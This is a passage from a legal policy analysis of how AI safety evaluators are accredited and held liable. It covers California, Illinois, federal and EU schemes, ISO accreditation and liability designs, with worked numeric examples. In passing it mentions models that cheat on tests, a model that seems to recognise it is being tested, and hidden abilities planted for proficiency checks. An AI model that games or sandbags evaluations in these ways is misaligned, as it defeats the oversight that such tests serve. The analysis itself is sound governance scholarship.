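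Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" as a technical term for the detailed rules on auditing financial statements. Much of what these rules cover on planning, evidence and records could apply to an AI audit, but they don't specify how many attempts a hacking test needs or how to score a model that cheats. A court would probably have to combine them with AI guidance from NIST and others, most of which is new and voluntary. Unlike California, Illinois seems to assume that suitable standards will exist by 2028.

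### The federal bill on licensed verifiers

In June 2026, two members of Congress released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have a federal centre license independent verification organisations. Six members of the House introduced part of that plan as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was still with House committees in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), so none of it is law.

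The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the frameworks are good enough. This assessment would address the weakness in the Illinois audits.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has strict licensing rules for verifiers. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the plan turned out to be materially misleading, if the verifier didn't follow it, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Methods could become obsolete quite often, since models outgrow benchmarks within a year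 or two.

The government would also have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved didn't keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then failed to make. Unlike under a negligence standard, a careful verifier could lose its licence over an honest error. In the earlier example of a model just above a release threshold, a sound test of 400 attempts wrongly cleared the model about one time in six. A verifier that relied on such a test for five borderline models would wrongly clear at least one about 58% of the time (1 − 0.841⁵).

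Such a rule would give verifiers a strong reason to look for and report dangers. It would also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, since having flagged a problem might later save their licence. Readers could then struggle to find the serious warnings among the defensive ones. The bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a verifier's licence could also depend on a political judgement about how valuable the model is.

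BillTrack50 reports that the federal bill would override state laws imposing new obligations on developers in areas including auditing. It could therefore override the audit requirement in Illinois. California's register might remain in force because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors, not developers, but a court would have to decide whether the federal law overrides it too.

### Notified bodies and external evaluators in the EU

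The EU has the most developed system for officially approving evaluators, but it covers few of those discussed so far. Under the AI Act, national authorities designate organizations, called notified bodies, to check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A developer of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body's assessment if it hasn't fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices needs such an assessment if existing product law requires it. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, assess their own systems.

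A notified body must be competent and independent of the developers it assesses, and can't offer them consultancy that would conflict with that independence. It must also carry liability insurance unless the state covers the risk. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements or fails in its duties.

TÜV Rheinland had this kind of official designation when it approved PIP's quality system, so designation doesn't guarantee that a body will catch a fraud. The AI Act goes further than the EU court's reading of the medical device rules in one respect. If a notified body examining an AI system's technical documentation isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

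General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT don't need a notified body's approval. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice instead agree to use "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators for models with the most serious risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code refers to expertise, technical skill and security, but no authority certifies that an evaluator qualifies. The developer decides first, and the European Commission can question that decision later.

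The five legal schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Status in autumn 2026 | Whose work it covers | What it does about misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, California | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditors of controls needed to comply with state law | Makes them describe limitations and gaps; can remove them from the register |
| SB 813, California | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Auditors that apply for the status | Agency must set procedures to consider material misrepresentations |
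| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Auditors of large frontier developers | Makes them describe their methods and the information they reviewed |
| FRONTIER Act, United States | Bill in committee | Licensed verifiers of the very largest developers, and other auditors | Licence revoked for a misleading plan or for approving a model that proves too risky |
| Notified bodies, EU | Enacted | Bodies that check certain high-risk systems | Authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw designation |

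### What ISO accreditation certifies

Evaluators could seek accreditation without waiting for legislation, because a system already exists for testing laboratories in other fields. National bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess laboratories against the main international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and accredit them for specific tests. A laboratory accredited only to measure lead in water can't claim accreditation for its bacteria tests. The standard also applies to software, and American laboratories must be accredited to it to test security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme.

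Several of its requirements address problems that recur in AI evaluation. A laboratory that invents a method must validate it for its intended use. It must evaluate the uncertainty in its measurements, keep technical records and report any departure from its method. If it declares that something passes or fails, it must document a *decision rule*, which explains how it allowed for uncertainty and the risk of a wrong verdict. The preregistration example used a decision rule to clear a model only if it succeeds in 58 or fewer of 400 attempts.

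The standard also separates test results from opinions. Only authorised staff may give an interpretation such as "the model cannot carry out intrusions", and the laboratory must document the basis for it. An assessor who asked for that basis might have stopped the testing firm from publishing its conclusion.

An accreditation body examines a laboratory's competence, not every report. Assessors visit periodically and look at a sample of the work. They also need technical experts of their own to decide whether a laboratory has properly validated a new hacking test, and few people have that expertise.

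Laboratories also have to compare their performance with others' where possible, often through proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample. For AI evaluators, an organiser could prepare models with hidden abilities that it knows about and see which evaluators find them. Suppose a careful evaluator finds such an ability 95% of the time and a careless one finds it half the time. If each tests five models and may miss one, the careful evaluator passes about 98% of the time and the careless one about 19%. This would measure elicitation directly, without requiring agreement on the best harness. The organiser would need new models each time, though, and an evaluator that knows it is being examined will probably try harder than usual.

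ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI responsibly. An accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the certifier assesses the company. This work differs from safety evaluation because no one has to find out whether a particular model can, for example, break into a network.

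An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a developer has a system for managing AI risks, but not that its latest model is safe or that its system card is complete. A developer that put the certificate next to a safety claim about the model, without explaining this difference, could mislead readers even though the certificate was genuine.

### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to tell readers how much confidence an AI audit deserves. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from audits with limited time and access to continuous checking that could detect deception by the developer. They recommend the first level as a starting point for developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the highest levels feasible yet.

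Accreditation describes the auditor, but the levels describe the audit, so they would show if an accredited laboratory that got three days with a model did only a shallow audit. They are also more detailed than the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance, because they were designed around problems such as access to a model's internals and the possibility that the company is lying.

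If courts or contracts adopted the levels, they could make the standard of care more precise. An auditor that claimed the second level would have to show that it had the access and did the work for that level, and couldn't defend itself by pointing to others who do less. But readers could easily mistake a level for a safety score, even though a dangerous model can go through a very thorough audit. The levels are also still a proposal, and no authority checks whether an auditor has labelled its own work correctly.

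### Whether there are standards to accredit against

Industry groups have argued that this is premature. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California legislators that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups warned that compulsory audits without these would be costly and inconsistent, and could damage trust in AI and auditing.

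Accreditation means little if assessors have no suitable standard to measure a laboratory against, and an official list can make weak auditors look better than they are. When the US regulator for public company auditors began work in 2003, it could adopt the accounting profession's existing standards while it wrote its own. AI evaluation has no comparable set of standards, and a regulator that hurried to approve one might turn a weak practice, such as testing with a single harness, into an official rule.

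Supporters reply that registration would help create the missing standards. TechEquity Action told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AB 1405 would help document and advance good practice and build a profession of qualified auditors. The enacted law could do this modestly, because every registered auditor must list the standards it applies. If 40 auditors register and 35 cite the same document, a court will have much better evidence of what is "widely recognized" than it has today. Complaints could also show which practices cause problems.

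But auditors can cite a document without following it closely, and the final law no longer requires them to publish enough detail for outsiders to check. The agency would have to investigate to find out whether auditors do what they claim in the register, and the law lets it investigate only after someone complains.

The industry's argument also partly supports regulation. In a letter on AB 1405 that the Assembly committee quotes, the Chamber and its allies wrote that AI auditors should be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. That would require an authority to certify and discipline them. Some developers have accepted this. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic's June policy framework suggested that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and provide public or pooled funding so that they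 don't depend on any one developer.

The objection is stronger against accrediting methods than against rules of conduct. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but an authority doesn't need to wait for them to agree before requiring evaluators to keep every log, disclose who paid them and report how many times they ran a test. Most of these rules could apply to capability reports as well as compliance audits, but California would first have to widen AB 1405's definition of a covered audit.

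## Proposals on who should be liable and who protected

Suspending a careless evaluator protects its future readers, but it doesn't compensate anyone a misleading report has already harmed. Liability can do both, provided the evaluator can pay and has some reason to expect a lawsuit. Negligence is the usual rule today. Scholars and legislators have proposed stricter rules, narrower rules and compulsory insurance, but mostly for financial auditors or AI developers, so the proposals need some adjustment to fit evaluators.

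### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an evaluator can earn $1 million in renewed contracts by writing a lenient report, but faces a 5% chance that a misled reader will prove the failure in court and win $10 million. The evaluator's expected liability is $0.5 million (0.05 × $10 million), so the lenient report is still profitable. The figures are invented, but they show which changes to the law would matter.

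| Damages | Evaluator's assets | Expected liability | Average gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Enough to pay | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $20 million | Enough to pay | $1 million | None |
| $10 million | $5 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |

Doubling the damages only makes a wealthy evaluator break even, and it makes no difference to an evaluator with $5 million, which can't lose more than it has. Even damages of $1 billion would leave the smaller firm's expected liability at $0.25 million. Leniency would stop being profitable for that firm only if claimants proved their case more than 20% of the time. Requiring evaluators to keep every log could make cases easier to prove, and so deter a small firm more than larger awards would.

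The real chance of proof may be well below 5%, since many readers can't show that the evaluator owed them a duty. The firm, rather than the person who wrote the report, pays the damages, and an employee whose bonus depends on renewals may have left long before anyone sues.

### Strict liability with a cap

Under strict liability, a claimant can win without proving carelessness. Langenbucher sets out the traditional case for applying it to *gatekeepers*, outsiders such as auditors who can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to approve its work. Courts wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care required. Third parties who lost money are also more willing to sue than a client that wanted a lenient report, and the gatekeeper can't use its contract with the client to limit its liability to them.

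Suppose lenient reports lead to a $10 million loss 15% of the time, but claimants can prove carelessness in only a third of those cases, which gives the 5% used above. Careful reports lead to the same loss 3% of the time, through honest error. Under strict liability, a lenient evaluator expects to pay $1.5 million and a careful one $300,000. Leniency then costs an extra $1.2 million and earns only $1 million. But careful evaluators would have to add $300,000 to the price of every report to cover errors that they couldn't reasonably have avoided and wouldn't have to pay for under negligence.

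Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, proposed making gatekeepers strictly liable for any securities-fraud damages that their client pays after a judgment or settlement. They couldn't defend themselves by showing that they had investigated carefully, but they could limit their share to a percentage that they agreed and disclosed. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also wanted a form of strict liability but preferred a cap based on fees. As Partnoy (2003) describes it in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, the gatekeeper would pay no more than a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client.

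Either cap can make liability too small to deter leniency. If the developer pays the evaluator at most $1 million a year and liability is capped at five times that amount, the evaluator can lose only $5 million. The extra expected cost of leniency falls to $0.6 million, so leniency is profitable again. The multiple would have to be above eight to prevent this. Under Partnoy's rule, an evaluator that accepted 10% of the damages would face an extra expected cost of only $0.12 million. Readers would know the percentage in advance, though, and could ask why an evaluator so confident in its conclusion had accepted so little of the risk.

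Neither design fits AI evaluation well. Under Coffee's formula, a nonprofit that takes no money from developers would have a liability cap of zero. Partnoy's rule applies only when the client has paid damages for fraud, so it wouldn't help the hospital group in the running example if the developer had honestly believed the testing firm's report.

Critics of strict liability also worry about its effect on prices. An evaluator that can't tell honest developers from dishonest ones has to charge them all for the average risk. Suppose nine honest developers each create an expected liability of $0.1 million and one dishonest developer creates $2 million. The average is $0.29 million, almost three times an honest developer's own expected liability. If five honest developers stop commissioning reports, the average rises to $0.48 million, which gives the remaining honest developers more reason to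 stop too.

### Langenbucher's case against strict liability

Langenbucher argues that the usual objections apply more strongly to AI gatekeepers, by which she means private firms that check whether AI developers and users comply with the law. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts such as materiality, but experts still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean.

The rules are also new and changing. Legislators have tried to anticipate the risks of AI, and some of their rules will turn out too broad or too narrow. Langenbucher's example is New York City's hiring law, whose required measure of bias captures some forms of discrimination and misses others. The outcome of a lawsuit under rules like these is hard to predict, which makes litigation and insurance expensive. Cautious gatekeepers might respond by recommending more compliance work than the risk justifies.

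She adds that AI gatekeepers usually see only part of a client's data and model, so they often aren't the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. The public may still read a narrow certificate as approval of the whole product.

Many AI gatekeepers are also start-ups with little reputation to lose. Suppose an established evaluator would lose $15 million in future profits from other clients if someone proved that its report was lenient. If it would also owe $10 million in damages, even a 5% chance of proof gives it an expected loss of $1.25 million, so leniency doesn't pay. A start-up has no such profits to protect and might win its first customers by giving them easy certificates. Large accounting firms have more reputation to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

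Langenbucher's argument from unsettled concepts is most convincing when nobody can say whether a report was wrong. Before holding an auditor strictly liable for certifying a hiring tool as fair, a court would have to choose a definition of fairness. If a report said "the model cannot carry out network intrusions" and the model then carried one out, a court could much more easily find the report false. Unsettled standards also make negligence harder to judge, because the court has to decide what a careful evaluator would have done. Strict liability is therefore more workable for reports on dangerous abilities than the argument suggests, though it would still make evaluators pay damages for honest errors.

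Her point about reputation partly supports more liability, because something else has to restrain a start-up that has no reputation to protect. But start-ups tend to have few assets, which is a better reason to doubt that strict liability would restrain them. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and the same 15% and 3% chances of loss would face an extra expected cost of only $0.6 million for being lenient.

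Langenbucher acknowledges that few people have proposed strict liability for AI gatekeepers. The more realistic alternative to her plan is ordinary negligence, which the plan doesn't rule out.

### Accreditation and disclosure after past failures

Langenbucher would instead have authorities accredit gatekeepers and require them to be independent, on the model of the EU's notified bodies. Clients would set up something like an audit committee, the group of directors who deal with a company's auditor so that management can't pressure it. Its members would need to know enough about AI to understand the findings. Gatekeepers would publish their testing standards and methods in general terms and issue a short certificate or score for each client. She accepts that published methods would lose some of their commercial value and that standards might become fixed too early.

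The short certificate could allow misleading omissions, because readers would learn how a gatekeeper usually tests but not necessarily what happened in a particular test. A firm could publish an excellent method, test a model with it ten times and certify the model on the best result. To prevent that, the certificate would also have to state the number of runs, what the gatekeeper couldn't examine and any departure from the published method.

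Rules set in advance also have a poor record of preventing scandals. TÜV Rheinland's official designation didn't prevent the PIP fraud, and Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors working under detailed rules. But investors and clients could already sue auditors in some circumstances, and that threat didn't prevent those frauds either. Credit rating agencies, which were regulated much less than auditors, failed before the 2008 financial crisis. These cases show that accreditation isn't enough, but they don't show that stricter liability would have worked better.

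After Enron, the United States created the PCAOB and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients. After Wirecard, Germany raised the cap on auditors' liability to the companies that hire them, and removed it for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. After the PIP scandal, the EU began requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits. French judges later found that such a visit would have exposed PIP's fraud.

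Negligence liability can cover failures that no rule yet addresses. In the PIP case, no rule expressly required TÜV to compare gel purchases with the number of implants, but the judges in Aix still found it careless to miss the mismatch. This is a good reason to keep negligence liability alongside accreditation, especially for AI, where evaluators will probably make new kinds of mistakes.

### Liability only for knowing or reckless falsehoods

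A legislature could instead make evaluators liable only if they knew a report was misleading or didn't care whether it was. The EU rule for credit rating agencies is fairly similar, though it also covers gross negligence. Honest evaluators would have little to fear. But if claimants could prove such knowledge or indifference only 1% of the time, the expected liability for the lenient report would fall to $0.1 million, a tenth of what it earns. After 2008, the United States made it easier to start a fraud claim against a rating agency, but Langenbucher says the change had limited effect in practice.

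This rule also rewards evaluators for not looking for faults in their own tests. In the example of the blocked network scanner, the testing firm would be safer if nobody opened the logs, because it could then truthfully say that it hadn't known about the fault. The rule deals better with selective reporting. An evaluator that runs a test ten times and publishes only the lowest score knows about the other nine scores, and its logs can help prove that it knew.

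A legislature could require proof of recklessness for difficult judgements, such as how much elicitation was enough, but only ordinary negligence for simple tasks, such as checking that the tools worked and reporting the number of runs.

### Compulsory insurance

If the evaluator with only $5 million had to carry $20 million of insurance, a misled reader could collect the full award. But the insurer would pay the damages, so the evaluator would have little reason to be careful unless carelessness raised its premium.

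If a lenient report had a 5% chance of leading to a $20 million award, an insurer that could recognise lenient evaluators would charge them about $1 million more per report, which would cancel their gain from leniency. If it couldn't recognise them, it would charge all evaluators the same, and lenient ones would keep the $1 million gain. To tell them apart, insurers would have to inspect evaluators' work, because there appear to be no court rulings yet from which to estimate the risk. Insurers could also make evaluators pay the first part of any award.

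Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so victims of the worst reports might have to rely on the evaluator's own assets. The law could avoid this by requiring insurers to pay victims first and then recover the money from the evaluator.

The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to have liability insurance. Langenbucher finds the Act unclear on whether this insurance must cover claims by third parties or only those by the developer, and thinks the second reading is more likely. If she is right, a body could comply with the Act without being insured against claims by third parties such as patients.

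### Narrow findings, disclaimers and exit

More liability can also make reports less useful. Tuch (2017) notes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent their clients' wrongdoing. An evaluator could try to avoid liability by reporting only narrow yes-or-no findings, such as whether the model succeeded within a fixed number of attempts.

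A report limited to what the evaluator can prove is better than an unsupported claim that the model is safe. But testers often learn things that don't fit a yes or no, such as that the model seemed to recognise the test, or that it failed a task only because of a fault an attacker could easily fix. A cautious lawyer might cut these observations because the evaluator can't prove them, leaving the report with fewer false statements but more misleading omissions.

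Disclaimers create a similar problem. Readers can't tell a weak test from a strong one if every report warns them not to rely on it for any purpose. This is another reason for courts to favour specific limits over general disclaimers.

Liability could drive out the evaluators that can afford to compensate their readers and leave the work to those that can't. Suppose an evaluator makes $100,000 in profit on a report but faces a 2% chance of a $10 million judgment even if it is careful. Its expected loss is $200,000, so it should refuse the job. A competitor with only $500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10,000 and it can accept the job.

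This argument supports limiting damages for honest mistakes, or requiring insurance, but not protecting every evaluator. The testing firm could easily have checked its harness against a known success before publishing. Readers are better off if the threat of a lawsuit makes firms run that check, or makes those that won't leave the field.

### Protecting evaluators from developers

Some evaluators need protection from the companies they test. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, warn that legal barriers and technical interference can obstruct outside audits. They cite an auditor who called the law probably the biggest barrier, because automated data collection often breaches a website's terms of service and might also violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., declined to treat researchers' breaches of terms of service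 as crimes under that Act. Farley and Lansang report that auditors remained worried even after courts had interpreted the Act more narrowly.

A safe harbour could prevent developers from suing good-faith evaluators, or suspending their accounts, for testing a model without permission. It might require evaluators to avoid harming outsiders, protect personal data and tell the developer about serious weaknesses before publishing them. An evaluator that broke into another organisation's network during a test would lose the protection.

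Stopping developers from suing evaluators over unauthorised tests gives the public more information. But if the law also stopped a hospital from suing an evaluator that carelessly told it a model was safe, evaluators would have one less reason to make that information accurate. A statute that simply protected "good-faith evaluation" could block both kinds of claim by accident, because careless people usually act in good faith. The statute should therefore state whose claims it blocks.

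Developers might also sue an evaluator for wrongly reporting that their model is dangerous. It makes sense to require them to prove that the evaluator knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, much as an American court did when a company sued Moody's over its rating, because a developer can publish its own evidence and usually knows its model better than anyone else. A hospital that relied on a falsely reassuring report is in a much weaker position, so ordinary negligence is a fairer standard for its claim.

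### The liability shield in early drafts of SB 813

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, began as a bill to protect developers. Its sponsor, the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of the private bodies that would certify AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said developers with a certificate would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving developers "near total immunity" from claims for injury and property damage.

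Under that version, a defendant would have had a complete defence if the AI system was certified when the injury happened, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The defence would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified system but still puts it in self-driving cars, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family couldn't have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The committee also warned that companies would have had reason not to investigate certified systems, because knowing about a danger could weaken their defence.

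Certifiers would have competed for customers, and the bill's only penalty for bad work was losing their designation. The liability shield could also have made leniency more profitable. If a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected claims, the developer can afford to pay far more than $1 million for one that is easy to get.

Supporters thought that independent experts could update standards faster than government agencies could, and that the bill would encourage companies to follow those standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims when a certifier set a bad one.

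In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a *rebuttable presumption*, under which courts would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the amended bill this way in May. Claimants in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would mostly have given the certificate more weight. The amended bill also no longer protected companies that merely used the system.

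Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom wanted more states to combine voluntary certification with some legal immunity. The California bill seems to have dropped the presumption by January 2026. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions, although its section on costs still mentions one.

Under the June 2026 draft, which still included a state standards commission, failing to meet a standard would not by itself create liability. July amendments from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that an audit under a published standard would be relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

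The enacted text of SB 813 keeps both rules in slightly different words. A claimant can't win just by showing that a developer or evaluator failed to meet a standard under the law, but can still argue that the failure was careless in the circumstances. A developer can use an audit as evidence of care, and the claimant can show that the audit was too narrow or that the developer ignored its warnings.

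SB 813's rule on audits applies to claims over the development, modification or use of AI. It doesn't mention claims that an audit report misled someone. The bill therefore gives the hospital group no new right to sue the testing firm over its report, and the firm no immunity if the group can sue under existing law.
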